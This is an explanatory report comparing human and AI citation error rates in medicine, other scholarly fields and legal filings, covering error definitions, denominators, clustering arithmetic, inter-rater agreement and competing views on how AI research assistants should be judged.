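# Human and AI citation errors: measured rates and what they imply for judging AI research assistants

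## Kinds of citation error and how their rates are counted

A citation identifies the source for a claim. Scholars cite earlier research, and lawyers cite statutes and court decisions. Some citation errors are small, such as a wrong year or a missing author. In more serious errors, the cited work may not support the claim or may not exist. People made all of these errors long before computers could generate text. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make them too, and many scholars and lawyers now use LLMs to find sources and draft text. An *AI research assistant* is an AI system that finds sources and writes text that cites them, with or without live search.

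Researchers were counting citation errors well before LLMs. De Lacey, Record and Wade's 1985 study of medical journals was probably the first to check whether cited sources supported the claims they were cited for, according to *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge. In the four decades since, studies have used inconsistent terms and, worse, different denominators, so the same set of errors can yield a rate of 24% or 14%.

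### Errors in scholarly writing

A *bibliographic error* is a wrong detail in a reference to a work that exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) contains a typical one. Its reference to a brain-imaging study of prose and code writing lists only four of the study's six authors, omitting Huang and Liu. A reader can still find the study by its title.

*Quotation errors* do more harm. Medical researchers use "quotation" for any claim with a reference attached, with or without quotation marks, so a quotation error means citing a real source for something it does not support. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, calls the error *major* when the source fails to substantiate the claim, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. One article in his collection cited a paper by Lowe as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of esophageal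 cancer, but Lowe's paper was about treatment and did not discuss causes.

In a *minor* quotation error, the source broadly supports the claim but a detail is wrong. The standard example is an article that referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) takes this example from De Lacey. Deciding whether an error is major or minor takes judgement. Mogull classifies as minor a claim that blood levels of retinol showed no association with cancer, although the cited study had found this only for breast cancer. A reader interested in another cancer might well call that error major.

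A *secondary quotation* cites a work that only repeats a claim, such as a review article cited for a disease's incidence when another paper first reported the figure. The claim may be correct, but Baethge and Jergas note that many researchers still count the citation as an error because the reader does not find the original evidence, the wrong people get the credit, and secondary quotations are often inaccurate. Of the 15 studies in Mogull's main analysis, four included secondary quotations among the errors, four reported them separately, and seven did not report them.

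*Misquotation* is narrower. It means words inside quotation marks that do not appear in the source. A lawyer's brief from before LLMs, in the case *Gametek v. Zynga*, has the phrase "so theoretical and broad" where the source reads "so abstract and sweeping". (Some medical authors use "misquotation" for quotation errors in general, which is a pity, since a text search can settle the narrow kind and not the broad one.)

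*Retracted work* is a publication that its journal or authors have formally withdrawn, usually for error or misconduct. One example is the *Lancet* case report on codeine and breastfeeding that Retraction Watch's *Guest post* revisits twenty years later. Citing that report to discuss its retraction is fine, but citing it as evidence about codeine is an error, even if the reference is accurate and the report supports the claim.

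A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. Denny and colleagues found a 2025 paper citing "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", supposedly from the proceedings of a computing-education conference, but they could not find that title there or anywhere else they searched. The term applies whatever the cause. Topaz and colleagues, in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, name three possible causes: paper mills (businesses that sell manufactured papers), deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI. A typing error does not count as fabrication. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives the example of "Smtih" for "Smith", which leaves the work easy to identify.

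Many cases fall between bibliographic error and fabrication. Another reference in Denny and colleagues' set gives the correct title, venue and identifier of a real paper on AI code generation, but credits it to three prominent scholars who did not write it. Under a strict definition of fabrication, such a hybrid is a bibliographic error because the work exists. Denny and colleagues count it as fabricated because it contains verifiably invented information. Topaz and colleagues check only the title, so they would not count a hybrid with a real title as fabricated. The choice of definition can change the count substantially, since 17 of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues classed as fabricated were hybrids.

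An *unmatched reference* is one that a database search fails to find. It may be fabricated, garbled or merely missing from the index. Denny and colleagues began with 464 suspicious references, 239 of them unmatched by title, and kept only 30 after searching by hand. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, could not check each of the 111 million references in their study. They treated the share of unmatched references before LLMs as ordinary noise and counted only the later excess. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but does not identify which ones.

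### Errors in legal citations

American case citations fit more information into less space. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the *reporter citation*, "997 F.2d 762", means that the case starts at page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, which prints federal court decisions. The *pincite*, 767, is the exact page where the cited words or ruling appear. The parenthesis gives the court and the year. A checker has to test each part, and all the parts should agree.

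Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort legal citation errors into five types, which they drew from real court filings:

- *Non-existent citation.* A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. This is the fabricated reference in legal dress.
- *Case name mismatch.* The name belongs to one case and the reporter citation to another. A Pennsylvania attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that, in the commercial database Westlaw, leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
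- *Incorrect pincite.* The case is right and the page is wrong. The *Gametek* brief sends the reader to page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68.
- *Verbatim misquote*, which is misquotation as defined above.
- *Content misrepresentation.* The case exists but does not support the proposition, often because the lawyer has misstated its *holding*, the ruling on the legal question before the court. One attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove in a defamation suit; the decision contains no such rule. In a medical journal this would be a major quotation error.

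You can't tell from any of these types whether a person or an AI system made the error. Liu and colleagues also found slips in briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". One wrong digit in a volume number can make a real citation look just like one an AI system invented.

They built the taxonomy to test software that looks for such errors. This software is scored on *recall*, the share of real errors that it flags, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose a brief has 25 bad citations and a checker raises 50 flags, 20 of them correct. Its recall is 20/25, or 80%, and its precision is 20/50, or 40%. A checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall, but its flags wouldn't help anyone find the errors. Researchers often combine the two measures in an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which is 53% in this example.

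### Denominators

Mogull's review shows that the quotation error rate depends heavily on whether errors are divided by references or by quotations. The studies he pooled had found 804 quotation errors. Dividing by the 3,337 references available for checking gives a rate of 24.1%. But authors often cite one reference several times for different claims (13 times in one extreme case). Mogull put the number of quotations at 5,535, which makes the rate 14.5%. Most of the original studies had divided errors in the text by entries in the reference list and reported the result as a percentage, which Mogull calls a "mixed metric".

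The correction is partly an estimate, because many studies never recorded how many quotations their references corresponded to. For those studies, Mogull multiplied the number of references by 1.66, the average number of quotations per reference in the few studies that had counted both. Baethge and Jergas used 1.56. When a reference had several quotations, some studies recorded only the worst error, one recorded the mildest, one took the first quotation in the text, and others did not explain their choice.

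Rates *per paper* instead measure how many papers contain at least one error. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) takes its headline figure, about 36 per 10,000 papers, from Topaz and colleagues' audit of biomedical papers. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for the same audit in early 2026. Both can be right if the larger figure counts fabricated references, since some papers had more than one.

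For courts, the natural unit is the filing, but there is no denominator. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a running list of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, takes up one row but includes ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so it can be counted as one decision or eighteen errors. Charlotin cautions, in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. No one can turn its count into a rate without knowing how many filings were clean.

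Tests of AI systems also count errors per *query*. Dahl and colleagues, whose 2024 data Liu and colleagues reuse, asked models to state the central holding of a given case, so each answer counted as one success or one failure. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight models write legal documents from 92 prompts. They counted each case citation, more than 8,000 or roughly 11 per document, and scored only non-existent cases and mismatched names as errors. If 5% of a model's citations were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 43% of its documents with 11 citations would contain at least one error, so the same model could be reported as having a 5% error rate per citation or a 43% error rate per document.

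### From references to papers

The arithmetic behind that last figure is worth doing slowly. If each reference has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, then a paper with *n* references is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The share of papers with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Zhao and colleagues estimate *p* = 0.27% for fabricated references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, in August 2025. With 50 references per paper (their sample averages about 51), 0.9973^50 is 0.874, so 12.6% of papers would contain at least one fabricated reference. Baethge and Jergas's pooled estimate for major quotation errors in medicine is *p* = 8%. For papers with 40 quotations, 0.92^40 is 0.036, so about 96% would contain at least one major error.

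Both shares are too high, because errors are not independent. An author who pastes in one reference without checking it has probably done the same with others. Ansari analysed 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found when it scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If the references had been distributed at random, they would have appeared in about 99 papers, but they appeared in only 53, and one paper had 13. Denny and colleagues' 30 were in 14 papers, with seven in one paper. HealthDay quotes Topaz describing a biomedical paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

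Errors cluster, but most of the clusters are small. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a handful of bad papers accounted for the whole problem and found that the growth came mostly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched.

A second formula doesn't assume that errors are independent, so it works even when they cluster in the same papers. The share of papers affected equals the average number of errors per paper divided by the average number per affected paper. If 0.27% of references are fabricated and each paper has 50 references, the average paper has 0.135 fabricated references. If affected papers had 1.89 each, as in Ansari's set, about 7% of papers would be affected, rather than the 12.6% expected under independence. If every reference in each affected paper were fabricated, the share would be only 0.27%.

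Papers contain an average of 3.2 major quotation errors, but the share of papers with at least one can only be guessed. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report the percentage of articles with at least one quotation error of any kind, but dropped the analysis because so many studies left that number out. The share of papers with a major error would be 40% if affected papers averaged eight such errors, and 80% if they averaged four.

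Error rates can also look similar only because they are in different units. One paper in 277 is 0.36% of papers, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is a share of references. Converted to a share of papers, with the same allowance for clustering, Zhao and colleagues' figure is about 7%, nearly twenty times the other estimate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits in a table and lists different definitions and matching methods, so some of the gap may come from differences in what each team counted.

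### Raw output and finished work

*Raw output* is what an AI system produces before any person or separate program has checked it. *Finished work* is the paper or brief that an author publishes or files, after whatever checking it received. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 92 prompts measured raw output. The 8% rate for major quotation errors describes finished work, mostly articles that co-authors, reviewers and editors had a chance to correct. Comparing the two rates directly therefore compares unchecked work with work that has usually been checked. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that error rates from experiments that ask models for references are probably an upper bound on the rates in actual use, because no human has had a chance to catch the errors.

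Rates from finished work can also make AI systems look more accurate than they are. The 0.27% is a share of all references in the sampled papers, including those no AI system helped produce. A reference that a model invented is counted only if an author kept it and a journal printed it, so the figure doesn't measure how often models invent references. The sample also leaves out papers that reviewers rejected, and Denny and colleagues expect the problem to be larger among submissions than in published papers. The studies of human quotation errors sampled published articles too, so they don't show how many errors scholars' own first drafts contain.

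## Three views on how AI citation errors should be judged

People can agree on an error rate and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Some compare AI systems with humans, who also make plenty of citation errors. Others think that inventing a source is a different kind of failure from misreading one, and that tolerance for it should be close to zero. Still others hold whoever signs the work responsible for every citation in it, regardless of where an error came from. Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Several of those quoted below were discussing AI mistakes in general or penalties for authors, not proposing a standard for AI research assistants.

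### Comparing AI with people

A medical researcher who refuses to use an AI research assistant still relies on her own citations, and about 8% of the citations in her field's journals contain major quotation errors. Suppose an assistant, with the usual checking afterwards, would lower that rate to 4%. Rejecting the assistant for making any errors at all would keep the rate at 8%. This is the best reason to use the human rate as the benchmark, but it holds only if human rates really are high and the comparison is like for like.

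Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said something close to this about AI errors in general. Business Today (2025) reported that, at a company event in May 2025, he said he suspected AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* also reports him saying that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes. Amodei's company sells AI models, and his evidence was that Claude models had beaten people on factual quizzes, which are quite different from a literature review.

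Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit made a similar point in a 2024 opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, he said that lawyers can "hallucinate" too, when they shade facts or omit adverse authority. But Newsom was defending the use of LLMs to find the ordinary meaning of words, not briefs with bad citations, and he thought hallucination was less likely in that task.

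Anyone applying a human benchmark would need error rates for particular tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can reasonably rely on AI, quotes legal educators who tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. The paper recommends measuring errors task by task, letting users set their own thresholds, and recording how AI errors differ from typical human ones. It also reports a complaint from a representative of pro bono organizations that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. If readers trust AI output more, they will check it less, so an AI system with the same error rate as a person could do more harm.

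A single human rate has another problem: people and AI systems may make different mixtures of errors. Take some made-up numbers. In every 1,000 citations, people make 80 major quotation errors and invent nothing, while an assistant makes 40 major quotation errors and invents 10 references. If a fabricated reference does *w* times as much harm as a major quotation error, the assistant does less harm when

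40 + 10*w* < 80,

that is, when *w* is below 4. So even people who agree on all the rates can disagree about the tool.

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, would set *w* below 1. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), he compares listing an AI-generated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. He says citing a real source for something it doesn't say is "much worse", because hallucinated references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature. He was objecting to the preprint server arXiv's one-year ban on authors who submit hallucinated references, and to the cost of checking, since some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. He didn't propose a human benchmark for software. Liu and colleagues in effect set *w* at 1 for legal work, because they consider both inventing a case and misrepresenting a real one to be "pointing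 to made-up law".

Miller's claim that fabricated references are obvious is hard to accept. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) quotes Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software, as saying that AI systems often combine pieces of genuine publications into something that "looks real to a human being". Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. An author who searches for such a title to check it may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

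High human error rates do not always make people more lenient about AI. Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found errors in about a fifth of the 229 citations they checked, and took this as grounds for caution. They argue that LLMs learn from the published literature, so an AI system may repeat the human errors in it. If they are right, an AI system's error rate includes some errors that people made first.

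### Near-zero tolerance for invented sources

Topaz and colleagues write in a *Lancet* letter, excerpted by beSpacific, that an author who cites something implicitly asserts that the source exists and that it supports the claim. When an author misreads a real source, only the second assertion is false. A sceptical reader can correct that mistake by looking up the source, but has nothing to look up when the source doesn't exist. The evidence then "is fictional", as Topaz and colleagues put it in a passage quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

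The factual premise of this view is that careful people almost never invent sources. Zhao and colleagues write that non-existent citations should "occur with near-zero probability in carefully produced scholarly work", though they were explaining why such citations are useful for measuring hallucination, not proposing a rule for editors. In April 2026, Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, similarly told Naddaf and Quill that citations had many inaccuracies before generative AI, but that fabricated ones are "a whole different problem".

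Some people think a hallucinated citation should disqualify a paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, compared a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts" and thinks it has no place in the literature. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, bars authors from resubmitting a manuscript if she finds a hallucinated citation in it.

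Their best argument is that a fabricated reference gives readers reason to doubt the rest of the paper, even when it supports nothing important, because it is evidence of how the authors worked. A careful scholar can misread an article but can't have read one that doesn't exist. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who reports suspected fabricated references in education journals, told Grove that such references mean an author is "just throwing in references without reading the work", and he called a one-year ban the minimum. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, asked why anyone should trust authors to scrutinise their data if they don't check their references.

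The inference is reasonable but can be wrong. Cabanac first became concerned when a dental journal cited a garbled version of one of his own preprints. A co-author of the dental paper said an LLM had suggested the reference and it had slipped in during drafting, and the journal corrected it to cite the real preprint. Naddaf and Quill describe how an author in a hurry might ask an LLM to format a reference list and not notice that it has reworded titles or added works. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, said some authors had shown that a translation tool caused the problem and that the rest of their paper was sound. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

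People who agree that invented references are unacceptable still disagree about the penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper that contains one, Retraction Watch reports. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, says retraction should depend on what the reference contributes to the results. In a paper published in March, he and Hosseini argued that references in a review article can serve as its data, in which case inventing them is data fabrication. Topaz would retract when the invented references are central to the conclusions, but thinks a correction may be more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are invented. In his audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and he thinks many of those were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked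 an AI tool's output. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, noted that misconduct requires intent, which universities have to judge.

"Near zero" also needs a number, because a limit that sounds strict when applied to references can still allow errors in a large share of papers. If one reference in 10,000 were invented, and papers had 50 references each, about one paper in 200 would contain an invented reference, assuming they were scattered at random. That is a higher share than the one in 277 that Topaz and colleagues reported with alarm.

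### Responsibility of whoever signs

Lawyers have long signed work that other people drafted, and LexBlog applies the same duty to AI in an article written for the legal software company Clio. It argues that a lawyer who signs a document vouches for all of it, whether it came from a paralegal, a junior associate or an AI tool. Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, which the article cites, is a little softer. It requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, not a guarantee that everything is true. A California appeals court reasoned similarly in December 2025 when it fined attorney Fahim Farivar over a brief that contained made-up quotations. Although he denied using AI to write it, the court fined him because the reason for the errors didn't matter, according to Daily Journal's *Reasons for AI errors don't matter, panel sanctions for not checking work* (2025).

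Scholarly authors have a comparable duty. Bauchner and Rivara base their call for retraction, which is as strict as any, on the principle that researchers who agree to be authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper". Nakken and colleagues also assign authors the "primary responsibility" for accurate citations.

One practical attraction is that nobody has to find out whether a person or a machine made the error. Often nobody can. Human and machine errors "can often overlap", as Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill. Another is that readers only ever see the finished work. If an assistant gets a share *r* of its citations wrong, and checking catches and fixes a share *d* of those errors, the share that reaches readers is

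*r*(1 − *d*).

If an assistant invents 5% of its references and checking catches 99% of the invented ones, 0.05% of its references will be invented and still reach print. If it also misreports the source in 5% of its citations and checking catches half of those, 2.5% will get through. The raw output has equal numbers of both errors, but the finished work has fifty times as many misreported sources as invented ones. People who judge only the finished work therefore need to know *d* for each kind of error.

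They also need someone who can do the checking, and Liu and colleagues give reasons to doubt there always will be. In their experiment with ChatGPT models released up to late 2025, newer models put more citations in each document than older ones and cited lesser-known cases, which take longer to verify. When filers skip the work, it falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. According to LexBlog, the court in the 2025 California case *Noland v. Land of the Free* denied the opposing side its legal fees because that side should have caught the false citations. People without lawyers are worse off, since they usually can't afford commercial case databases and often don't know that AI systems invent cases.

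Checkers can also lose concentration. In LexBlog's example, only one of a brief's 19 citations is false, and a lawyer who finds the first several accurate starts to trust the rest. Clio sells software that links citations to their sources, so it has a commercial interest in telling lawyers that they are responsible for verification, but the example is realistic.

Judging only signed work leaves out a common use of AI. When someone at home asks an assistant a medical question, the answer they read, including its citations, is raw output that nobody has signed, and it is also the finished work.

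### Real sources cited for the wrong thing

A month after calling fabricated citations a different problem, Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete rather than wholly invented, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". He called Topaz and colleagues' audit "simplistic" and its subject, fabricated citations, "low-hanging fruit". His two remarks are compatible, since fabrication can be a different kind of error and still be the lesser problem.

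Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, make much the same argument about law. They call invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An AI system could answer yes and cite a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals. But the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is therefore wrong for this user, even though the citation exists, is on topic and is correct about the 30-day rule.

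They would count a legal claim as *warranted* only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case at hand, is current, and has the legal standing the system gives it. A dissenting opinion presented as binding law would fail the last condition. Their small pilot used answers they wrote themselves, so it shows how such scoring could work but does not measure how often real systems fail.

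Hosseini's word "biased" also covers a problem that is even harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found signs that papers with fabricated references also favour prominent authors in their *genuine* references, more than similar papers do. Each of those genuine references might pass every check, because the bias is in which works the papers cite.

Hosseini gave no count to support "bigger", but the published rates fit his claim. The 8% rate of major quotation errors in medicine is about thirty times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for fabricated references in biomedical papers. However, the two rates have different denominators, and the 8% comes mostly from articles that people wrote without AI, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems misuse real sources. Zhao and colleagues do call misused real citations more prevalent and harder to detect than fabricated ones.

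### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers, because people weigh the errors differently. But a good part of it depends on facts that researchers can measure:

- How often do people misreport their sources? The higher the rate, the easier it is for an AI system to match. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and a benchmark of 8% would be far too lenient in a field where careful authors get 1% wrong.
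- Did people invent sources before AI? Liu and colleagues say that fabricated legal citations "existed but were rare", and point to a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. The audit by Zhao and colleagues can't settle the matter for scholarship, because any references that people invented before LLMs are hidden in its baseline of ordinary noise.
- How do AI systems compare with people on each type of error? A system could misread sources less often than people do and still invent more of them. Miller expects invented references to disappear within "a few years, even months". Liu and colleagues found no steady decline in the ChatGPT models they tested.
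- Does checking catch each type? Shockman says that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, and infers that publishers catch a large proportion. Zhao and colleagues followed preprints into journals and found that most of the non-existent references survived. Both could be right, since a study of published papers leaves out every manuscript that an editor rejected. Software doesn't catch everything either: in Liu and colleagues' tests, a checker built on the 2025 model GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers.

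## How often scholars misreport the works they cite

In medical journals, roughly one citation in six misreports its source in some way. This estimate comes from Baethge and Jergas, who pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. In each study, researchers took claims from published articles, looked up the works cited for them and judged whether those works supported the claims. On average, 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations, minor errors 7.8% and secondary quotations 5.3%. (These add up to more than 16.9% because each average comes from a different set of studies. All 46 gave a total, 36 gave figures for major and minor errors, and only 18 did so for secondary quotations.)

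The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, so AI caused almost none of these errors. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last to measure errors made almost entirely without AI.

The confidence interval describes the average across studies, and individual studies vary far more. The 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%. An editor therefore can't infer much about her own journal from the average. Knowing the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, helps only a little, because journals with higher impact factors had slightly fewer errors (a correlation of −0.25).

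Scholars do not appear to have become more accurate over those four decades. The estimated trend in the error rate is almost exactly flat, but its confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.02 a year, on a log-odds scale) is wide enough that a rate of 16.9% could have fallen to 13% or risen to 20% over ten years.

Few of the errors are in unimportant citations. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message and 74% as moderately important.

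### Why the estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a 2015 review by Baethge and Jergas, had put the error rate at 25.4%. When they applied their new method to the same 28 studies, they got 17.0%, so their newer estimate is lower because the method changed, not because scholars became more careful.

The drop comes from changing the denominator from references to quotations. If researchers check all 156 quotations of 100 references and find 25 errors, the rate is 25% of references but 16% of quotations. The main analysis in 2015 used references. For the 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas used the number of quotations wherever a study reported it. For the other 22 of the 46 studies, they estimated that number with Mogull's method, multiplying the number of references by 1.56, a ratio they took from 14 studies.

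The adjustment is about the right size to explain the change, since 25.4% divided by 1.56 is 16.3%. The match isn't exact because some studies had their own quotation counts and a pooled average doesn't shrink in strict proportion to the rates it combines.

This correction can make the error rate too low. Suppose the researchers had checked only one quotation for each of the 100 references and found 25 errors. The error rate would then be 25%, and multiplying the denominator by 1.56 would count the 56 unchecked quotations as correct. The correction can also give too low a rate when researchers check every quotation but record only the worst error for each reference, as several teams did.

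There are signs that this happened. The 22 studies with an estimated denominator had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% in the 24 studies that needed no estimate. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the adjustment gives 19.8%, which closes most of the gap. The gap may also exist because researchers who count quotations are more thorough and so find more errors. Either way, the pooled figure is more likely to be too low than too high, and Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative. By the standards these researchers applied, the true average for medicine could well be nearer one in five than one in six.

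Mogull's 14.5% leaves out secondary quotations, which he put at 10.4%. Excluding them from the 2015 review lowers its rate from 25.4% to 21.5%, a cut of about 15%. The same proportional cut would bring Baethge and Jergas's 16.9% down to 14.3%, close to Mogull's figure. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two reviews were independent, because all 15 studies in Mogull's main analysis are also among Baethge and Jergas's 46.

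### What cited authors think

Researchers who set out to count citation errors may look harder for them than an ordinary reader would. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, instead surveyed the cited authors. They emailed 127,928 corresponding authors (those who handle a paper's correspondence), showing each one a paragraph from an article that cited their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

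That is almost the same as the rate in medicine, but the match is partly a coincidence, because respondents judged whether citations were appropriate rather than whether they were accurate. Some objected to a citation because another paper would have been a better choice. Others accepted citations that a strict checker would have marked as errors. Of those who thought the citing article oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate.

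Respondents also answered a more direct question about whether their article supported the claim. They said it fully supported the claim in 62.4% of cases, partially supported it in 29.5%, was unrelated to it in 6.5%, and contradicted it in 1.6%. These answers therefore give an error rate of 8.1% if only unrelated and contradicted claims count as errors, and 37.6% if partially supported claims count too.

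Only about 2% of those invited took part. Wakeling and colleagues think spam filters blocked many of the invitations, which would not have biased the answers. But authors annoyed by a citation may have been keener to reply, and authors in general have a reason to be lenient, since being cited helps their careers. It's hard to say which effect is larger. About four fifths of the respondents worked in the health or life sciences. Rates in the five broad disciplines ranged from 13.1% to 20.4%, a spread that chance could explain.

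Wakeling and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Pavlovic and colleagues that found a lower error rate, 9.2%. The team checked 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited biomedical papers that its own members had written. Three team members screened the citations, then consulted a paper's first author only about apparent errors. The first author could clear citations the screeners had wrongly suspected but couldn't catch errors they had missed, which would lower the measured rate.

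### Fields outside medicine

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, reported a 25% error rate in a random sample of 250 citations from some of the most prestigious science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. According to Times Higher Education, however, about half of these errors (12.9% of the sample) were citations that the researchers judged "impossible to substantiate". Typically, a one-sentence methods section said that the authors had used another paper's methods. Checking the cited paper would show what those methods were, but not whether the authors had followed them.

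This is a fair complaint about scientific writing, but most medical researchers would not have counted it as a quotation error. The remaining errors are the 8.5% of citations that the source did not support and the 3.6% that it supported only in part, for a total of 12.1%. With a sample of 250, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

With Benjamin Riley, the same two researchers then checked five leading history journals. They reported that 24.27% of citations did not substantiate the claims they were attached to, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. They think the true rate is higher, because some of history's citation conventions made references hard to check. Their dataset, *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis* (2021), grades whether the source substantiates the claim fully,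 partially or not at all. As in Wakeling and colleagues' survey, the error rate therefore depends on whether partly supported claims count as errors.

According to the 2015 review, one team checked 306 references in ecology and found that 7.2% did not support the claim, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary quotations. These add up to 23.9%, but ambiguous cases make up nearly half of that total. In psychology, a study of 3,347 claims in top journals found that about 19% either left out a crucial nuance or misrepresented the earlier research altogether (cited in Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025, *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*).

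The highest error rates for a broad range of cited papers come from biomedicine. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had life sciences students label 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited papers. The students marked 39.2% as errors. In more than a third of these, the reader could not tell what the paper was being cited for, often because it was one of several references bunched together. The researchers had added this category themselves, and without it the rate is 25.6%.

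Sarol and two of the same colleagues, Schneider and Kilicoglu, later used those labels to test AI models as citation checkers in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, performed best. They ran it on 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited papers, and it flagged 34% of the citations as wrong.

That 34% is not an error rate, because the model often misjudged citations. On the labelled citations, it was right 69% of the time and caught 51% of the errors. If errors made up 39% of the test citations, as they did in the full set, the model must also have flagged about a fifth of the accurate ones. A checker with those rates would flag about 25% of citations in a literature where only 17% were wrong.

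### How well the judges agree

All of these rates depend on someone's judgement, so it matters whether a second person would reach the same verdict. Researchers measure this with *Cohen's kappa*. It compares the share of cases on which two judges agree, *p*ₒ, with the share on which they would agree by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled reported kappa, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.73, which researchers conventionally call good.

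Good agreement still leaves a fair amount of doubt. Suppose two judges each call 17% of quotations wrong. They would agree on about 72% of quotations by chance alone (0.17² + 0.83²), so a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92%. Of every 17 quotations that one judge calls wrong, the other would also call about 13 wrong.

Much of the doubt concerns minor errors. The 2015 review found only one study that reported agreement on major and minor errors separately, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. If two judges with that level of agreement each found minor errors in 8% of quotations, only about a third of the errors each judge found would also be found by the other. The students in Sarol and colleagues' project began with a kappa of 0.18 for their verdicts and reached 0.31 with practice. They then reviewed one another's labels, which should have helped, but the AI checker's score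 of 69% still measures its agreement with labels that are not very reliable.

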